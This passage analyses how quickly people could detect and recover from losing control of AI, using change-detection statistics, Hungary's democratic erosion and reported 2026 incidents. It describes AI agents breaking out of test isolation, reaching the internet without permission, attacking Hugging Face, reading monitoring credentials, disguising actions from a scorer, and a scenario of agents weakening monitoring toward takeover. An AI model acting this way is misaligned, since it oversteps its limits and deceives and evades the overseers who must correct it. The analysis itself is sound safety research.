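Christiano said the slow part might look brief to an outsider. He expected AI of this kind to arrive shortly before progress became extremely fast, so only about a year might pass between things going wrong and an AI takeover. If recoverability fell from 90% to 10% over that year, a response that took six months would again leave only a 50% chance of success.

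### Slow causes and sudden losses

The table sorts the scenarios by how quickly their causes develop (changes in AI and in how people use it) and by how quickly people lose the ability to recover.

| | Recoverability falls slowly | Recoverability falls quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow causes** | Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | The "perfect storm" (Kasirzadeh); a state of vulnerability and a spark (Stix and colleagues); many systems failing together (Christiano) |
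| **Fast causes** | A government automates its tax office in one year, and the former staff retire over the next fifteen | AI research speeds up sharply, and a misaligned AI takes over |

The tax office is an invented example of a sudden change followed by a gradual loss of the ability to recover, a combination that researchers rarely discuss. The government could rehire its former staff in the first year or two, while they still remember how to do the work. Each year more of them retire or forget, so recovery keeps getting harder for a long time after the change. People could recover from a hasty decision like this if they reconsidered it soon enough.

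Three of the scenarios fit their shared cell imperfectly because each includes a slow decline before the final drop. In the repair model, this decline means that people lose nearly all of their chance of regaining control in one day only if the trigger comes early. If it comes late, they have already lost most of that chance. A patient misaligned AI whose abilities grow steadily also belongs in this cell if a surprise shutdown would have worked until the AI attacked.

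Some accounts combine gradual and sudden loss. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a slow weakening that ends when a critical event causes a catastrophe. In its worked example, however, the event is AI displacing human labour until people cannot afford to live, which could take decades. Watching wages and employment would help people prepare for an event that slow. For a cyberattack, it would also help to keep spare generators and practise for blackouts.

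Gradual disempowerment could also end suddenly. Jedlička notes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order and settle a society's path for decades or even permanently. Suppose people have lost half of their influence over twenty years, and the army is still mostly human. A protest movement tries to force the government to limit AI, and some soldiers refuse to break it up. The government survives and replaces its remaining human soldiers with machines within a few months. People would then have lost their last means of forcing a change much faster than they lost the first half of their influence.

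## Could people recognise the loss while it is happening?

If a government replaced its soldiers with machines, people would notice within days, but they might not realise for years what they had lost. Detection delay, the time between a change and somebody recognising it, adds to the response time. If the delay is long, even a fairly slow decline can pass the point where control can be regained before people respond.

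### What people would see

If control is lost at a sharp threshold, everything people can measure may look the same the week before as it did a year earlier, especially if a misaligned system is hiding its aims. People find out when the system acts, or when they try to stop it and fail, and by then it is too late to regain control.

Some sharp thresholds would be easier to see coming. If a government announces that it will connect one AI system to all its power stations on 1 March, people know the date in advance, but they may still not know that they cannot undo the connection.

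Gradual erosion produces many more visible signs than sudden loss, such as hospitals training fewer radiologists, companies losing the engineers who understood their code, and officials approving AI decisions without reading them. But each sign also has an innocent explanation. A hospital, for example, may train fewer radiologists because it needs fewer. Like the figures for AI use, these signs don't measure recoverability directly, so people can agree on all of them and still disagree about whether society could regain control.

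### False alarms and delay

A regulator could measure each month how long staff take to restore a service without AI, but the readings would vary by chance. Raising the alarm after one bad month would produce many false alarms, while waiting for a long run of bad months would delay the response.

Factories faced the same trade-off in the 1920s and 1930s, when they began using charts to monitor quality. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reviews the work of the statistician Gary Lorden, who showed in 1971 roughly how short the delay can be. His result concerns CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), a method that keeps a running total of the evidence for a change.

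Each reading adds a score to the total. If the readings follow a bell curve, and the change would raise their average by d standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of the chance variation), the score is

d × (x − d/2)

Here x is how far the reading lies above the old average, in standard deviations. The total never falls below zero, and the regulator raises the alarm when the total reaches a fixed level. The average score is −d²/2 before the change, so the total keeps dropping back towards zero, and d²/2 afterwards, so the total climbs.

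Lorden found that if false alarms come γ months apart on average, the best achievable delay is roughly

ln γ / I, where I = d²/2

I is the average amount of evidence in one reading. The delay is also an average, but for the worst case, in which the readings before the change left the total at zero.

With one false alarm per 100 months, ln γ is about 4.6. For a shift of half a standard deviation, I is 0.125, so detection takes about 37 months. Detecting a shift of three standard deviations takes about one month.

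| Shift, in standard deviations | Delay with a false alarm every 100 months | Delay with a false alarm every 1,000 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 months | 55 months |
| 1 | 9 months | 14 months |
| 3 | 1 month | 1.5 months |

The delay in detecting a change depends far more on the size of the change than on the tolerance for false alarms. Making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the delay by half, whereas halving the size of the change quadruples it.

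More frequent readings also help people detect a change sooner. In a sample run in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a shift of 0.1 standard deviations took 60 readings to detect. Sixty readings take two months at one a day, but one second at 60 a second. People can therefore catch small changes in a computer network much faster than small changes in a society that they survey once a year. The extra readings must contain new information, though. Testing the same ten employees every hour reveals little more than testing them every day.

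### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula becomes accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, and one every 100 months is too many. For the half-deviation shift, an alarm level of 4.6 would keep false alarms more than 1,000 months apart. A closer approximation by the statistician David Siegmund suggests that the regulator could lower the level, accept a false alarm every 100 months and detect the shift in about 15 months instead of 37. For a shift of 0.1, the formula gives a delay of more than 900 months, which cannot be right, because raising the alarm at random about every 100 months would detect the shift sooner.

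Fifteen months is still a long time, but a better method would not shorten it. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain, George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is the best method by Lorden's measure if the alarm level is set exactly right. The proof assumes that the change is sudden, that the readings are independent of each other, and that the regulator knows how they behave before and after the change.

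A regulator watching for loss of control would not know in advance what the change will look like. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) shows that a wrong estimate of the change reduces the evidence in each reading, which slows detection. For example, if the regulator prepares for a shift of one standard deviation and the real shift is half that, the average score after the change is 1 × (0.5 − 0.5), or zero, so the running total of scores rises only by chance.

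In the extreme case, a system hides its aims perfectly. The readings are the same before and after it becomes dangerous, so the shift and I are both zero. No number of readings will help the regulator, who would still get false alarms.

### Slow drift

A slow drift is harder to detect than a sudden change of the same size, because the early readings contain almost no evidence of it. Suppose the average moves three standard deviations evenly over ten years, or 0.025 standard deviations a month. Lorden's result does not cover this case, but if we extend his reasoning to it, the evidence adds up to 4.6 after about 35 months, compared with about one month for a sudden shift of three standard deviations.

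Even 35 months is optimistic, because it assumes the regulator knows when the drift began and how fast it is. The regulator may also compare each reading with recent ones. If it defines "normal" as the average of the previous two years, each new reading will be only about 0.3 standard deviations above normal, however far the drift has gone.

But a later alarm can still be more useful. When the alarm for the gradual shift comes, after 35 months, the average has moved by less than a third of the eventual three standard deviations, so most of the change is still to come. The regulator finds out about the sudden shift after a month, but by then the whole change has happened.

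### Attempts that nobody made

Detecting a change is easier than showing that people have passed a point of no return. If they have passed it, every realistic attempt to regain control would fail, including those nobody has made. One success would show that they haven't passed it, but a failed attempt leaves open whether a different one would work.

Some evidence can support the conclusion that people have lost the ability to regain control. Several serious attempts using different methods might fail. Another country that relies on the same AI system might try to remove it and fail. Engineers might establish that the only people who could authorise a shutdown have lost their access. This last evidence is the strongest because it explains why attempts would fail and does not depend on how many people have tried.

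A failed petition is much weaker evidence, since a government order might work where a petition did not. A lack of attempts is weaker evidence still, because people who believe it is too late will not try, and so may never discover that they were wrong.

### The erosion of democracy in Hungary

Hungary shows how these problems arise in practice, although AI played no part there. Hungarians gradually lost the ability to remove their government in a fair election, and each election was an attempt to do so.

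According to BTI (2026), a country report on Hungary, the Fidesz party won enough seats in 2010 to change the constitution, after a financial crisis and years of public anger at the previous government. Fidesz, led by Viktor Orbán, passed a new constitution through parliament in April 2011 and a new election law that December. The government also put loyalists in charge of the courts, the prosecutor's office and the media authority. The laws were public from the day they passed, so people could notice them without a statistical test, but they disputed how much the laws mattered.

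V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, uses thousands of experts to score democracies from 0 to 1. *The Autocracy Playbook* (Saravakos, 2026) reports that Hungary's score fell from 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 in 2023. V-Dem announced that Hungary was no longer a democracy in March 2020, when *Autocratization Surges* (Lührmann, Maerz and colleagues, 2020) used data for 2019 to classify it as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds multiparty elections but lacks enough of the freedoms that make them fair.

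Freedom House, an American organisation that also rates democracies, reached a similar verdict that spring. Its *Nations in Transit 2020* (2020) lowered Hungary's score from 51 to 49.4 out of 100 and changed the country's label from "Semi-Consolidated Democracy" to "Transitional or Hybrid Regime". Filippov (2020), in *HUNGARY*, described Hungary as the first country to fall two categories in these reports. The new label got the attention, although the final drop was only 1.6 points and most of the decline had happened earlier.

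Both organisations changed their labels about nine years after the laws of 2011. Hungary did not stop being a democracy on the day parliament voted, so the new labels were not necessarily nine years late. V-Dem recalculates its scores for past years as its data improve, and *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) now dates the change to 2018. Measured from then, V-Dem's announcement came one to two years after the change. The delay depends on which moment counts as the change, and in a gradual decline people can reasonably choose different ones.

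V-Dem makes the same trade-off as the regulator in its current method for spotting countries in decline. It looks for yearly drops of more than 0.01 and declares a decline only once they add up to more than 0.1. Nord and colleagues explain that high thresholds prevent false positives. But a country that loses 0.012 a year would not qualify until the ninth year. V-Dem identified Cambodia's decline, which began in 2015, only with the data for 2025. It added Croatia at the same time, with a decline dating back to 2012. V-Dem had already listed Croatia in 2020 under an older method with a lower threshold, so the stricter method avoided some false alarms but identified Croatia's decline later.

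### What the 2026 election changed

Hungarian voters removed Orbán on 12 April 2026, after his party, Fidesz, had won again in 2014, 2018 and 2022. Anybody who treated those earlier elections as failed attempts to regain control had good reason to think that voters could no longer remove him. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, reports that the opposition party Tisza won 71% of the seats, more than the two-thirds it needs to amend the constitution. *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (RevDem, 2026) points out that Fidesz lost under the election rules it had designed to keep itself in power.

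The result does not show that V-Dem and Freedom House were wrong to judge Hungary's elections unfair or its institutions too weak, because a government can still lose under those conditions. V-Dem's 2026 report came out a month before the vote, so its scores do not reflect the change. The election does refute the stronger claim that voters could no longer remove Orbán. It is weaker evidence of how good their chances had been, because an event with a 20% chance can still happen.

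Removing a government is also only part of regaining control. Orbán's allies still hold many important posts, and he extended some of their terms before he left office. An analyst in WSOC-TV's *Following an election earthquake, Hungary ponders life after Orbán* said the new government had few ways to remove them beyond asking them to resign. In September, Carothers (2026) judged in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* that it was making energetic progress despite some stumbles.

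Other countries have had mixed results. Scheppele cites a study of 102 attempts since 1900 to reverse a slide into autocracy. Nearly 70% of them produced a democracy, but other researchers found that 90% of the democracies that recovered this way over the last thirty years began to slide again within five years. It may therefore take until 2031 to learn whether Hungarians have regained lasting control or only won one election.

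Hungary is in some ways an easy case. Its constitution required an election every four years, whether or not people thought it could remove the government, and Orbán gave up power when he lost. Nobody has scheduled regular attempts to take back control from AI systems, and a misaligned system might ignore the result of one.

### Hindsight

In 2023, a historian might well have said that Hungarians lost the power to remove Orbán with the laws of 2011. After April 2026, those laws, though unchanged, look like a serious obstacle that voters overcame. Rudolphina's *Parliamentary elections in Hungary* (2026), an article from the University of Vienna, described the result as having been almost unthinkable a few weeks earlier. Yet the result will probably soon seem inevitable.

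People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who were told that a particular outcome had happened rated it as more likely than people who were told nothing, whichever outcome Fischhoff named. Somebody looking back on a loss of control would similarly remember the warnings that came true, forget the ones that did not, and see a clear threshold where people at the time saw confusing signs.

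Dated predictions help to correct this. A reader who sees only V-Dem's 2026 report might conclude that people knew in 2018 that Hungary was no longer a democracy. The 2020 report shows that V-Dem announced the change only later. V-Dem had good reasons to revise the date, but the revised date reflects its current data, which people could not have acted on in 2018. Records of how quickly people noticed real AI incidents are useful for the same reason, if they include what people believed at the time.

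People might never find out when a total loss of control happened. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to work out when it had become unavoidable. If people survived without any power, they might depend on AI systems for the records they needed, and they might never get the chance to test whether they could regain control. Past experience is also a biased guide to this danger, because people can only look back on threats that humanity survived. Their records would contain no total loss even if one had once been very likely.

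## How quickly have real AI incidents been noticed?

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In the best documented case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit security flaws in software, and had tried to isolate them from the internet and each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

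The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content they reached was a set of solutions to the test they were taking.

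Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, said that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so detection took at most about five days. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruders had reached any of its data, not yet knowing that they were its own agents.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network on 19 July, and staff stopped the test. On 20 July they found evidence that linked their agents to Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced this the next day.

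The agents' actions against OpenAI's systems triggered the alert, but those actions had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring therefore did not detect the attack itself. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out about the attack, unless Hugging Face, whose investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server, had traced it first.

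### When did the delay begin?

Forlini (2026) says in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. This is correct counting from the end of the attack, but the agents had started to misbehave two months earlier. The dates below come from Axios and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

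| What happened | Date | Days until OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves a first message for other agents | 12 May | 69 |
| An agent gets onto the internet without permission | 26 May | 55 |
| A monitoring tool raises an alert | 27 June | 23 |
| The attack on Hugging Face begins | 11 July | 9 |
| The attack on Hugging Face ends | 13 July | 7 |

People at OpenAI saw some of these early signs almost at once. In late May an internal team noticed that an agent was using the improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet. After the alert on 27 June, the staff on call traced the activity to agents and decided that the test could continue. In early July the agents overloaded a piece of internal software until it stopped working. OpenAI's security team repaired it, closed some of the gaps and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know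 about the message board or understand why it mattered.

Most of the 69 days passed after somebody had seen a sign of trouble but before anybody understood it. Better sensors would not have shortened that part of the delay much. It would have helped more if the team that saw the message board in May had been talking to the team that handled the outage in July.

OpenAI calls the incident a warning shot and concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The alert of 27 June is also easy to pick out in hindsight, so we can't judge whether the staff on call were careless without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. METR could not settle this because its investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover how OpenAI investigated the incident. We therefore rely on OpenAI's own account of when it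 learned of each development.

The problem also continued after it was recognised. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the same family of models, but it then found one more version. It shut that version down on 29 July, nine days after it had made the connection.

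### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Axios reports that Meta has also admitted its models hacked real systems during testing.

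OpenAI reportedly learned in August that an Australian Medicare portal had been accessed on 18 June, and told the Australian government on 10 September. An incident in a May test of Google's Gemini was reportedly confirmed only in September.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
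| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | – | 30 July |
| Gemini test (Google) | May | – | September |

Disclosure dates can exaggerate how long detection took. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to find out, and then between ten days and six weeks to tell the government. At least three months passed between Anthropic's first breach and its announcement, but the company may have spent part of that time investigating.

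The table also leaves out every incident that nobody has found yet, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose ten incidents happened in May, and five take a month to discover while the other five take two years. By October we would know of five incidents, each with a delay of one month, although the true average is more than a year. A table made in October 2026 cannot show a two-year delay for any incident from 2026.

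People contained all of these incidents. The cases show how long it took to notice that AI systems were acting outside their limits, but not whether people's chance of regaining control had fallen. That chance had probably not fallen much in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI could still switch the agents off once it knew what they were doing.

### Would delays like these matter?

The table applies the smooth curve described earlier to these delays. It assumes that people have a 90% chance of regaining control when the delay starts and that they act as soon as they notice the incident. The width is the time it takes for that chance to fall from 90% to 10%.

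| Delay | Chance left if the width is one week | If the width is 80 days | If the width is 8.8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 3% | 85% | 90% |
| 69 days | Almost 0% | 17% | 89% |
| 3 months | Almost 0% | 6% | 89% |

If the chance of regaining control drops sharply at a threshold, even OpenAI's nine days would be too long. If it falls gradually over 80 days, nine days would reduce it only slightly, but the 69 days since the first message would remove most of it.

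The last column is misleadingly reassuring. OpenAI noticed its agents because they did something unusual on a particular day. A slow decline may have no such day, so people could take years rather than weeks to notice it. Even on the slowest curve, a delay of nine years would leave only a 9% chance of regaining control. We can therefore learn a lot from the 2026 incidents about how quickly companies notice a break-in, but very little about how quickly a society would notice that it had become dependent on AI.

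A delay in noticing one incident can also make the next delay longer. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, describes how this might happen in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and take over more of the company's work as staff delegated it to them. Eventually, governments and armed forces might depend on systems the agents controlled.

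Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 20% chance each month of discovering such an operation. The operation then has about a 7% chance of going undiscovered for a year. But if the agents weaken the monitoring so that the chance of discovery halves every month, the operation has a 65% chance of going undiscovered for a year, and almost the same chance of never being found. Nearly all of the company's chance of finding it comes in the first few months.

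The July incident provides a little real-world evidence of this possibility. According to Axios, the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. METR found that agents had disguised what they were doing in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The disguises were small, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than human investigators, but the investigators would have read the same transcripts.

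Cotra's personal impression is that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover, though that distance is hard to measure. The agents had not tried very hard to hide from people or to plan for the long term, and a takeover would require both. Cotra's more useful point is that people might not get another warning this clear, because later agents may hide better and companies may cover up problems.

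### A scale of warning levels

Several groups want to notice such problems sooner. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed borrowing a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts decide in advance which signs would suggest an attack is coming, such as a build-up of military equipment, and then look for them.

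Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list seven signs to look for in AI systems: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and a gradual drift away from safe behaviour. They found evidence of all seven in experiments, academic research or real use. They then defined a scale:

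| Level | What people observe |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research and controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and harm is widespread |

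Above a certain point on the scale, people can no longer restore a system to a safe state without destructive measures. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says that people can still change course at Level 3 but may start to lose this ability at Level 4.

The Hugging Face attack shows that the scale can be hard to apply. The attack started in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it reached a real company. The agents also operated outside their intended limits and got around safety mechanisms, which partly fits Level 4. Yet OpenAI regained control by shutting the agents down and rebuilding part of its network. An incident can look like Level 4 even when people can still stop it, because the levels mostly measure how alarming the AI's behaviour is rather than whether people can regain control.

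Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to be gradual, and Tkeshelashvili says in the Q&A that the most dangerous case is too gradual for anyone to notice in time. But six of their seven signs are actions by an AI system, which people would mostly observe as separate incidents. The seventh, drift, is gradual but refers to changes in the AI, not in the people who rely on it. If AI behaved perfectly while staff in hospitals and ministries forgot how to work without it, the scale would stay at Level 0.

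They also acknowledge that AI may fail in ways nobody has thought of, that systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. They don't say which level the world has reached.

### Looking from the outside

Companies know the most about their own systems but may not want to publish bad news. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI governance organisation Arcadia Impact, examines how much outsiders could detect from public information. The researchers interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, weapons monitoring and AI safety, and identified 12 kinds of evidence that a loss of control might leave behind.

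They concluded that outsiders could find useful clues, but could not detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public sources alone. Companies hold much of the most revealing evidence, such as internal logs. For example, they rated the chance of spotting an AI system that copies itself to new computers as low for outsiders, but high for anyone with a regulator's access to private data. They also warned that outsiders will see less as more AI runs on private machines instead of large cloud services.

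The study came out in June, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the attack mostly supports its findings. Both companies discovered the intrusion from inside their own systems. Cotra mentions that agents also left messages for one another on the open internet, including in Hugging Face datasets, but an outsider would have had to know where to look to find them.

Bollinger and colleagues describe two scenarios, one a single event and the other gradual. In the first, an AI agent escapes and gathers resources, which people could detect from unexpected network connections. In the second, an organisation deploys an agent legitimately, and the agent gradually does more than anyone intended. For this scenario, they suggest studying purchasing records, budgets and official filings, which are easy to obtain but less informative. They think the second scenario needs attention sooner because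 AI already has the abilities it requires.

They also found that people check AI less carefully as it proves useful, and hand over decisions they never meant to. To detect this, investigators would have to study how people respond to the AI. For instance, a hospital could insert 100 deliberate mistakes into its AI's recommendations each year and count how many the doctors catch. If the doctors catch 90 one year and 60 the next, oversight has weakened, even if the AI has not changed.

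The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, already monitors AI in real use by collecting conversations that users have posted publicly and looking for scheming, deception and similar behaviour. Bollinger and colleagues say it has documented hundreds of incidents. Each is a single event, and the total could reveal a trend only after correcting for how much people use AI and how often they post about it. If reports triple while use also triples, AI may be behaving no worse than before. The Observatory's method would also have missed the messages inside OpenAI, because there was no user to post them.

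### Has the loss of control already begun?

Some people think our ability to regain control of AI is already declining. In July 2026, the magazine Noema published *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, an essay by its editor-in-chief, Gardels, that cites the attack on Hugging Face and draws on an interview with Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

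Russell describes two transitions. The later one is when people no longer have a say in what happens, and he does not expect it to be sharp. The earlier one is the point after which researchers can no longer work out how to control AI before that happens. He says this earlier transition is much harder to perceive, and most of the people he talks to believe it has already happened.

The essay's title makes a stronger claim than these remarks. Researchers can be losing a race without people having begun to lose control. The attack on Hugging Face does not show this loss of control either, because OpenAI still had some control over its agents and used it to shut them down.

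The earlier transition can also be reversed. Suppose AI is six years from the level at which people lose control, and researchers need ten years to find a solution. On Russell's definition, the earlier transition has already happened. If governments then slow AI development so that reaching that level takes twelve years, and safety research continues at the same pace, the transition is undone. Until AI reaches that level, people can still change the outcome, although they have less time each year.

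Nobody knows either number, and the opinions of Russell's acquaintances are weak evidence about them. Researchers could test the claim indirectly by publishing dated predictions, for example about which tasks AI will manage by 2028 and which safety methods will work on that year's models. If the abilities keep arriving earlier than predicted and the safety methods later, Russell's acquaintances are probably right.

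Testing whether people are already losing the ability to regain control of AI would require repeatedly measuring how long it takes to notice comparable incidents, how long it takes to stop the systems, and how many copies the first attempt to stop them misses. For the attack on Hugging Face, those figures are nine days, another nine days and one version of the model. One incident cannot show a trend, but if the figures grow over several years of similar incidents or realistic drills, people are probably losing that ability. The number of reported incidents is a poor measure, because a company that doubles its chance of detecting an incident will report twice as many even if no more occur.

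Even good results would apply only to AI inside the companies that develop it. OpenAI could stop its test within hours of the alert because nobody outside the company depended on it. Tests of whether people can regain control of AI would therefore also have to include systems that people outside the company depend on, such as those that run hospitals or payments.

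## How should one decide when the threshold is unknown or may not exist?

Governments and companies must make decisions about AI long before anyone can measure whether people are losing the ability to regain control. Economists have studied similar choices about wilderness, fisheries and the climate since the 1970s. One of their earliest results was that keeping options open has a value of its own.

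### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when the development could not be undone. They concluded that if people will learn more about what the area is worth, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits makes development look better than it is. The comparison ignores the value of being able to decide later with more knowledge, which economists call quasi-option value. The economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar conclusion the same year. According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

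Suppose a government could hand its payments system to an AI but could never take it back. Using invented numbers, it would gain 10 if all went well, but there is an 8% chance that the handover would cross a threshold and the government would lose 100. The expected value of acting now is 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2, so the handover seems worth doing.

Suppose waiting a year would cut the gain to 8 but reveal whether the step is safe. The government would then take the step only if it was safe, so waiting is worth 0.92 × 8 = 7.36, about six times as much as acting now.

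The government may learn nothing during the year, however. Acting then would be worth 0.92 × 8 − 0.08 × 100 = −0.64, so it would do better to drop the plan and get zero. If the government learns the truth with probability q, waiting is worth 7.36q, which is more than 1.2 when q is above about 0.16.

Waiting is worthwhile if it has just a one-in-six chance of revealing the truth, but with gradual erosion the chance may be lower. Officials who slowly forget how to run payments themselves may show no clear sign of it within a year. If q is only 0.1, waiting is worth about 0.74 and the calculation favours acting now, although the danger is as large as before. This argument for caution is therefore weakest when a danger is slow to become visible.

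Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. That may not be true of AI, because a government cannot watch its officials lose their skills by relying on a system it has not adopted. It might wait for years and learn nothing.

The country could learn from other countries or from a trial. Suppose it hands over a tenth of its payments to the system, so that the possible gain and loss are also a tenth as large. The trial alone is worth 0.12. If it reveals the truth with probability q, the chance to hand over the rest later adds 0.9 × 7.36q. The trial beats acting at once when q is above 0.16. Waiting requires the same probability, but a trial may reach it when waiting would not. The trial has to be large enough to reveal the danger, though, because a small one may miss problems that appear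 only when the whole country depends on the system.

### When waiting is the irreversible choice

So far, waiting has kept the government's options open, but it can take options away if an AI system is already in use and getting harder to remove.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous and will cause damage of 100 unless the government removes it. Removal costs 10 and works 90% of the time. Removing the system now has an expected cost of 10 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 12, compared with 20 for leaving it alone.

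The government could instead wait a year and see whether the system is dangerous. If it is certain to find out, and removal is still 90% likely to work, the expected loss is only 4, because the government will probably not need to remove the system. If the chance that removal works has fallen to 50%, the expected loss is 12, so the government gains nothing from the information.

Waiting is the better choice only if the year is likely enough to reveal the truth. The table shows how likely that must be, assuming the system does no damage in the meantime.

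| Chance that removal works after a year | Chance of learning the truth must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 50% | 100% |

On the slow curve used earlier, with a transition width of 8.8 years, the chance of regaining control falls from 90% to about 85% in the first year. Waiting is better if the chance of learning the truth that year is above 14%. If a government learns nothing, the required chance rises to 19% the next year and 25% the year after. Waiting might therefore be reasonable in the first year and a mistake by the third, even if nothing visible has changed.

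Removing the system can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be impossible to recover, as when people invest in fishing fleets that have no other use. A government that dismantles an AI system might lose the data and staff it would need to rebuild it. If so, keeping the system and removing it both have some option value, and the government has to compare the two.

### Thresholds that people notice at once

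Climate economists have modeled how to act near a threshold whose location is unknown. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) simulated a policymaker who learns about the threshold by watching how the climate responds in each period. The risk of an abrupt, irreversible change raised the best carbon tax by an amount that grew over time. The resulting policies lowered peak warming by up to 0.5°C. *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) found that the best tax is higher still if the policymaker dislikes not knowing the probabilities.

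In models of this kind, people notice immediately when they cross a threshold. Suppose a country hands one of its ten public services to AI each year, and exactly one of these ten steps, each equally likely, will cross the threshold. After four steps without trouble, the country knows it is still safe, so it has no reason to undo them, even though the next step has a one-in-six chance of crossing the threshold.

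This would be a dangerous assumption to make about AI, because a misaligned system might hide the crossing.

### A catastrophe that may already be on its way

Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, add a delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe. They compare this to skating on thin ice. The first crack makes the accident inevitable, but the ice holds for a while, and a skater who turns back will be closer to the shore when it breaks. In the model, people can observe only whether the catastrophe has happened, not whether they have crossed the threshold.

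They use the term "legacy of the past" for the probability that earlier actions have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it hasn't happened yet. In the example of the ten services, suppose that once the country crosses the threshold, there is a 20% chance of disaster in each later year. After four steps in four years and no disaster, the probability that the country has already crossed the threshold is about 33%. If it had taken all four steps this year, the probability would be 40%, because there would have been no time for a disaster to happen. If it stops after the fourth step and ten more years pass without a disaster, the probability falls to about 5%.

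Does the possibility of being too late weaken the reason for caution? Liski and Salanié find that it depends on how much people can still do to limit the damage. In simplified form, without discounting for the delay, the expected cost of one more risky step is

(1 − p) × h × D + p × M

Here p is the probability that the catastrophe is already on its way. If it isn't, the step has probability h of triggering it, which would cause damage D. If it is, the step adds M to the eventual damage.

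Suppose D is 100 and h is 5%. A country that is certain it is not too late then expects to lose 5 per step. If M is 1, a 50% chance of being too late lowers that expected loss to 3, so a step that gains 4 becomes worth taking. If M is 20, the same chance raises the expected loss to 12.5, and that step is not worth taking. The possibility of being too late therefore makes a country less cautious when M is smaller than h × D, and more cautious when M is larger.

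Liski and Salanié simulated both cases for a pandemic that might overwhelm the health system. A planner who gave great weight to the economy let infections rise to 50 units if certain that no collapse was coming, and to 110 if certain that one was. A planner who gave more weight to lives began with a strict lockdown, and kept it longer the more likely it was that a collapse was coming. As time passed without one, this planner relaxed the lockdown and eventually let infections return to their original level.

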